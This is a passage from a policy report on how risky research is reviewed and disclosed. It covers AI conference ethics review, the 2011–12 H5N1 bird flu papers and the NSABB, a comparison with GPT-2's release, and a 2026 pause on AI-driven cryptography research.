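The best evidence comes from ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) traced 446 flagged papers that later appeared elsewhere after ICLR rejected them or their authors withdrew them. In 217 cases the authors had done nothing visible about the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed the wording. Only 76, or 17%, had changed their methods or procedures, for example by adding a safety evaluation or restricting access to data. In the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read in full, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, but dropped those concessions after rejection.

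The 17% figure probably understates how often authors fixed real problems. Some flags are mistaken. At NeurIPS in 2022, Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of 419 flagged main-track papers. The study also leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. But some of the 76 may have changed for unrelated reasons.

Checklists give similar grounds for doubt. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined the forms from EMNLP 2025, one of the ACL's conferences. By their count, 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. Of those who answered "no" when asked if they had discussed risks, about one in six gave no explanation. Others pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical matters. Some papers may have had no risks worth discussing, and the Partnership itself asked little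 of minor advances, but it had feared empty responses like these.

Even a strict conference would have limited power to keep a method from spreading, because authors can post a paper online before submitting it, as NeurIPS explicitly allows. If the paper is then rejected, the authors miss out on the prestige of acceptance, but the method is already public.

### How much was the Partnership's doing?

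Conferences now do much of what the Partnership recommended, but most of these practices began before its recommendations. NeurIPS introduced impact statements and ethics review in 2020, and announced its checklist six weeks before the white paper came out. The Partnership cited the statements and the checklist as precedents. It based its proposal for peer review on one that Brent Hecht and other computer scientists had made in 2018. The ACL's checklist is largely based on the NeurIPS one, according to ACL Rolling Review.

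Iason Gabriel, who chaired the first NeurIPS ethics review, and Deborah Raji, who co-chaired the second, gave feedback that helped shape the white paper, so it and the NeurIPS reviews probably influenced each other. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up their own internal review processes and cited the NeurIPS review as one reason.

In the white paper, the Partnership left rules for deploying AI products to later work, although it acknowledged that the line between publishing AI research and releasing a product is often unclear. NeurIPS has since added another Partnership guide, on synthetic media, to the reading list for its code of ethics.

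The clearest signs of the Partnership's influence date from before the white paper. Solaiman and colleagues reported in November 2019 that Salesforce had tried out processes from the Partnership's project when it decided to publish its language model CTRL. Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon had used a Partnership steering committee to help design a contest for detecting deepfakes.

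## How were the 2011–12 bird flu papers handled, and how close is the comparison with AI?

*Nature* and *Science* published both bird flu papers in full in 2012, a few months after a US advisory board recommended removing the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The Partnership on AI's 2020 blog post *What the AI Community Can Learn From Sneezing Ferrets* presented the case as a lesson for AI, and the Partnership suggested exploring a similar board in its white paper. The case resembles the GPT-2 release in procedure, but the virus was far more dangerous than a text generator, and the US government had paid for the research.

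### Two papers and an advisory board

H5N1 is a type of influenza that has killed large numbers of birds. At the time, it rarely infected people and had not spread from person to person in a sustained way, but scientists feared it might mutate and start to do so. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, of which 340 were fatal, according to figures quoted in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. Some researchers thought this death rate was misleadingly high, because people with mild infections do not go to hospital and so are not counted, but others defended it.

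Two teams separately altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for people in influenza research. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both. The work had possible uses in developing vaccines and in checking viruses in wild birds for dangerous mutations.

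Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before any journal had published it. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts, and the press reported it widely. He had sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*.

That autumn both papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Accounts differ on who asked for the review. Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, traces the request to White House security staff, who took their concerns to the health department. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* instead attributes it to the editors of the two journals. The board could not forbid publication. It had 25 voting members, from fields such as microbiology,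 law enforcement and scientific publishing, and non-voting members from 15 federal departments and agencies.

On 20 December 2011 the NSABB recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board judged that full publication would do more harm than good. It worried mainly about deliberate misuse, and less about accidents in other laboratories trying to repeat the work. Authorised researchers were still to receive the full details. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* gives March 2012 as the planned publication date.

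### The moratorium and the reversal

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day moratorium on some experiments. They agreed not to do research that would make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and to stop experiments with live viruses that could already spread between ferrets. The moratorium did not restrict publication, although people often confuse it with the delay to the two papers. Both papers came out while it was still in force.

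In February a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers, and heard the views of the Dutch and Japanese governments. This time it recommended publishing both papers in full, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's.

The researchers extended the 60-day moratorium by almost eight months, after which three leading influenza scientists called for work to resume. In January 2013 the original signatories and one new signatory declared it over, as Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

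### Why redaction failed

Removing details from the papers made sense only if the scientists who needed them could still get them, and nobody had a working system for this. Someone would have had to decide which laboratories around the world qualified, send them the details and prevent leaks. Ehrlich writes that the NSABB searched hard for a balance between openness and security but did not find one. In 2014 she still considered it unresolved who should make such decisions and how to enforce them. OpenAI faced a small version of the same problem with GPT-2, when its agreements with four research partners each took a long time to negotiate.

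The review also came late. Ehrlich argues that the risk should have been obvious when the teams designed their experiments, since expert reports in 2004 and 2007 had listed this kind of work as needing particular scrutiny. Fouchier had announced his result publicly before the NSABB saw the papers, and there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research after scientists had submitted them to a journal.

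Secrecy then damaged trust in the board. Its members had sworn to keep the discussions confidential, so they could not correct inaccurate leaks or answer critics who had not read the papers.

The NSABB voted on revised papers in March, so its change of mind does not prove that its first recommendation was wrong. A third of the members who voted still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full.

Biologists had handled the timing better in the 1970s. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in February 1975 scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions for most of this work. They were discussing experiments they had not yet done, whereas the NSABB had to deal with finished results.

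### The government's part in self-regulation

Scientists stopped their experiments voluntarily, and the journals were free to ignore the NSABB, but governments had legal and financial power over the research. Before the March meeting, the Dutch government invoked European export-control law, which can require a licence to send sensitive technical information abroad.

At the end of the first day of the March meeting, the US government issued a policy on federally funded research with any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. If an experiment was likely to have one of seven worrying effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, officials had to check whether it was dual-use research of concern. If it was, they had to weigh its risks and could refuse to fund it. Epstein points out that the policy would have applied to both ferret studies if it had existed when the teams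 proposed them.

The government also contributed to the end of the moratorium. NIH presented a draft of stricter funding rules at a workshop in December 2012, and influenza researchers cited that workshop as one reason to resume work. The final rules, issued in February 2013, set seven conditions for funding the riskiest H5N1 experiments, including that the virus could also arise through natural evolution and that no safer method could answer the same question. A review panel above the funding agency could veto a proposal.

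In 2014 US government laboratories reported a series of safety failures, including shipping live anthrax bacteria by mistake and contaminating a milder flu virus with H5N1. That October the government stopped funding research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Some scientists, calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group, wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had measured the risks properly. Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the research was essential and that laboratories could do it safely.

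The health department ended its own funding pause in December 2017, when it adopted a new review process. By then the rules had become more cautious about publication. Under the 2013 version, researchers were expected to share their results broadly, but under White House guidance of January 2017 they were asked only to communicate them "responsibly". Epstein explains that broad sharing could sometimes make misuse more likely.

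In seven years, the health department reviewed only four proposals under the new process. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of another and rejected one. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein finds neither of two possible explanations reassuring: some respondents may have misunderstood the official definition, or the process may have missed most of the relevant work.

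All these rules, including an updated policy of May 2024, apply only to research that the US government funds. Extending them to private research would require new legislation or new regulations under existing law. In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to suspend funding for dangerous research of this kind and called for the 2024 policy to be replaced.

### How GPT-2 compares

| | H5N1 papers | GPT-2 |
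|---|---|---|
| Who decided what to publish | The authors and two journals | OpenAI |
| Who advised them | A government board, with input from other governments | Partners and experts chosen by OpenAI |
| What they considered withholding | Details of the method | Weights, training code and training data |
| Who could repeat the work | Specialist virus laboratories | Other AI laboratories, and students with donated computing |
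| Who paid | The US government | OpenAI |
| What anyone could enforce | Funding conditions and export law | OpenAI's contracts with its partners |

The two cases differ most in what there was to withhold. The NSABB wanted to announce the result and keep the method secret, because the virus's makers could lock the virus itself in a freezer. OpenAI published its method but withheld the model's weights, because anyone who has the weights can copy and use them without understanding how to make them.

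The dangers also differed. An altered virus could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic even if nobody published a paper about it, so it made sense for the virologists to stop their experiments. Delaying GPT-2's release dealt with most of the risk that worried OpenAI, because the model posed little danger while it stayed on the company's computers.

The NSABB was more independent than OpenAI's arrangement, in which the developer chose its own advisers and judged its own model. But the director of the NIH institute that had funded both studies took part in the board's March debate as a non-voting member. Ehrlich regards this as a conflict of interest, because an agency has a stake in promoting work it thought important enough to fund. She proposed replacing the NSABB with a presidential commission that would have its own staff and budget, set its own agenda and limit the funding agency's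 role.

A board for AI would face further difficulties. The NSABB and its working group spent hundreds of hours on two papers. Ehrlich expected her commission's workload to be manageable because very little biological research raises such concerns. In AI, reviewers at a single conference can flag hundreds of papers in a year, although most would not need review by a national board. The US government also had a list of pathogens and effects to help it decide which biological research to examine, whereas the Partnership on AI gave no threshold for dangerous AI research. Finally, a board without legal powers could not use the threat of lost government funding to influence a company that pays for its own research.

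### The cryptography pause of 2026

Recent work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, resembles the bird flu case more closely than GPT-2 does. AI laboratories have found methods that could help attackers, and a government has asked them to stop looking for more.

The first disclosure went smoothly. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used one of them to find a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a new US standard. Such schemes let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies of its findings to the US government and industry partners. In July it published its full results and, in coordination with the designers, announced the weakness on the standards agency's public mailing list.

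This followed the usual steps of coordinated disclosure. The case was easy because nobody was using HAWK yet, so publication put no users at risk. Anthropic wrote at the time that researchers should consider what to do if a model found a flaw with an immediate real-world effect.

A harder case soon followed, when Anthropic and OpenAI revealed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

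The defence is to replace the affected cryptography with newer standards, which rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish doing this in their own systems in the first half of 2027. Defenders therefore need many months, while an ordinary software fix often takes weeks, and publishing a full account of the method would be more dangerous during that time.

Reports differ on who else paused their research. The joint statement mentions no pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 2026) reported that the US administration had asked the laboratories to pause but that it was "unclear if all did". Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking agency (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 7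 December 2026). They said Google's work had almost stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

The evidence is stronger for OpenAI and Anthropic, because The New York Times had already reported that they paused at the NSA's request. The report about Google comes from Reuters' two sources. Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters. OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement and declined to comment further.

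The same sources said the NSA is considering lasting restrictions. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, and the agency might see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing cryptography research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She welcomes closer coordination between laboratories, security agencies and academics, and considers responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use and defenders need time to respond. But people trust a cryptographic system because it has survived serious attempts to break it, so research into attacks also shows defenders which systems are safe. She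 also argues that a few laboratories cannot keep mathematical discoveries to themselves, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

The strongest reason to stop the research, and not just its publication, is that someone could steal an unpublished result. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might do this. As with a virus that could escape from a laboratory, the danger begins before anyone publishes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such sensitive work is done and who sees the results.

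A pause also gives competitors time to catch up. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

Security clearances could provide a way to share sensitive details only with vetted scientists, which the NSABB lacked in 2012. But they would exclude many of the people who do the work, because American AI companies employ experts from around the world. One source warned that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research if the government classified it. The virologists also told the public what their moratorium covered and how long it was meant to last, but neither the NSA nor the companies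 have published the terms of the cryptography pause.
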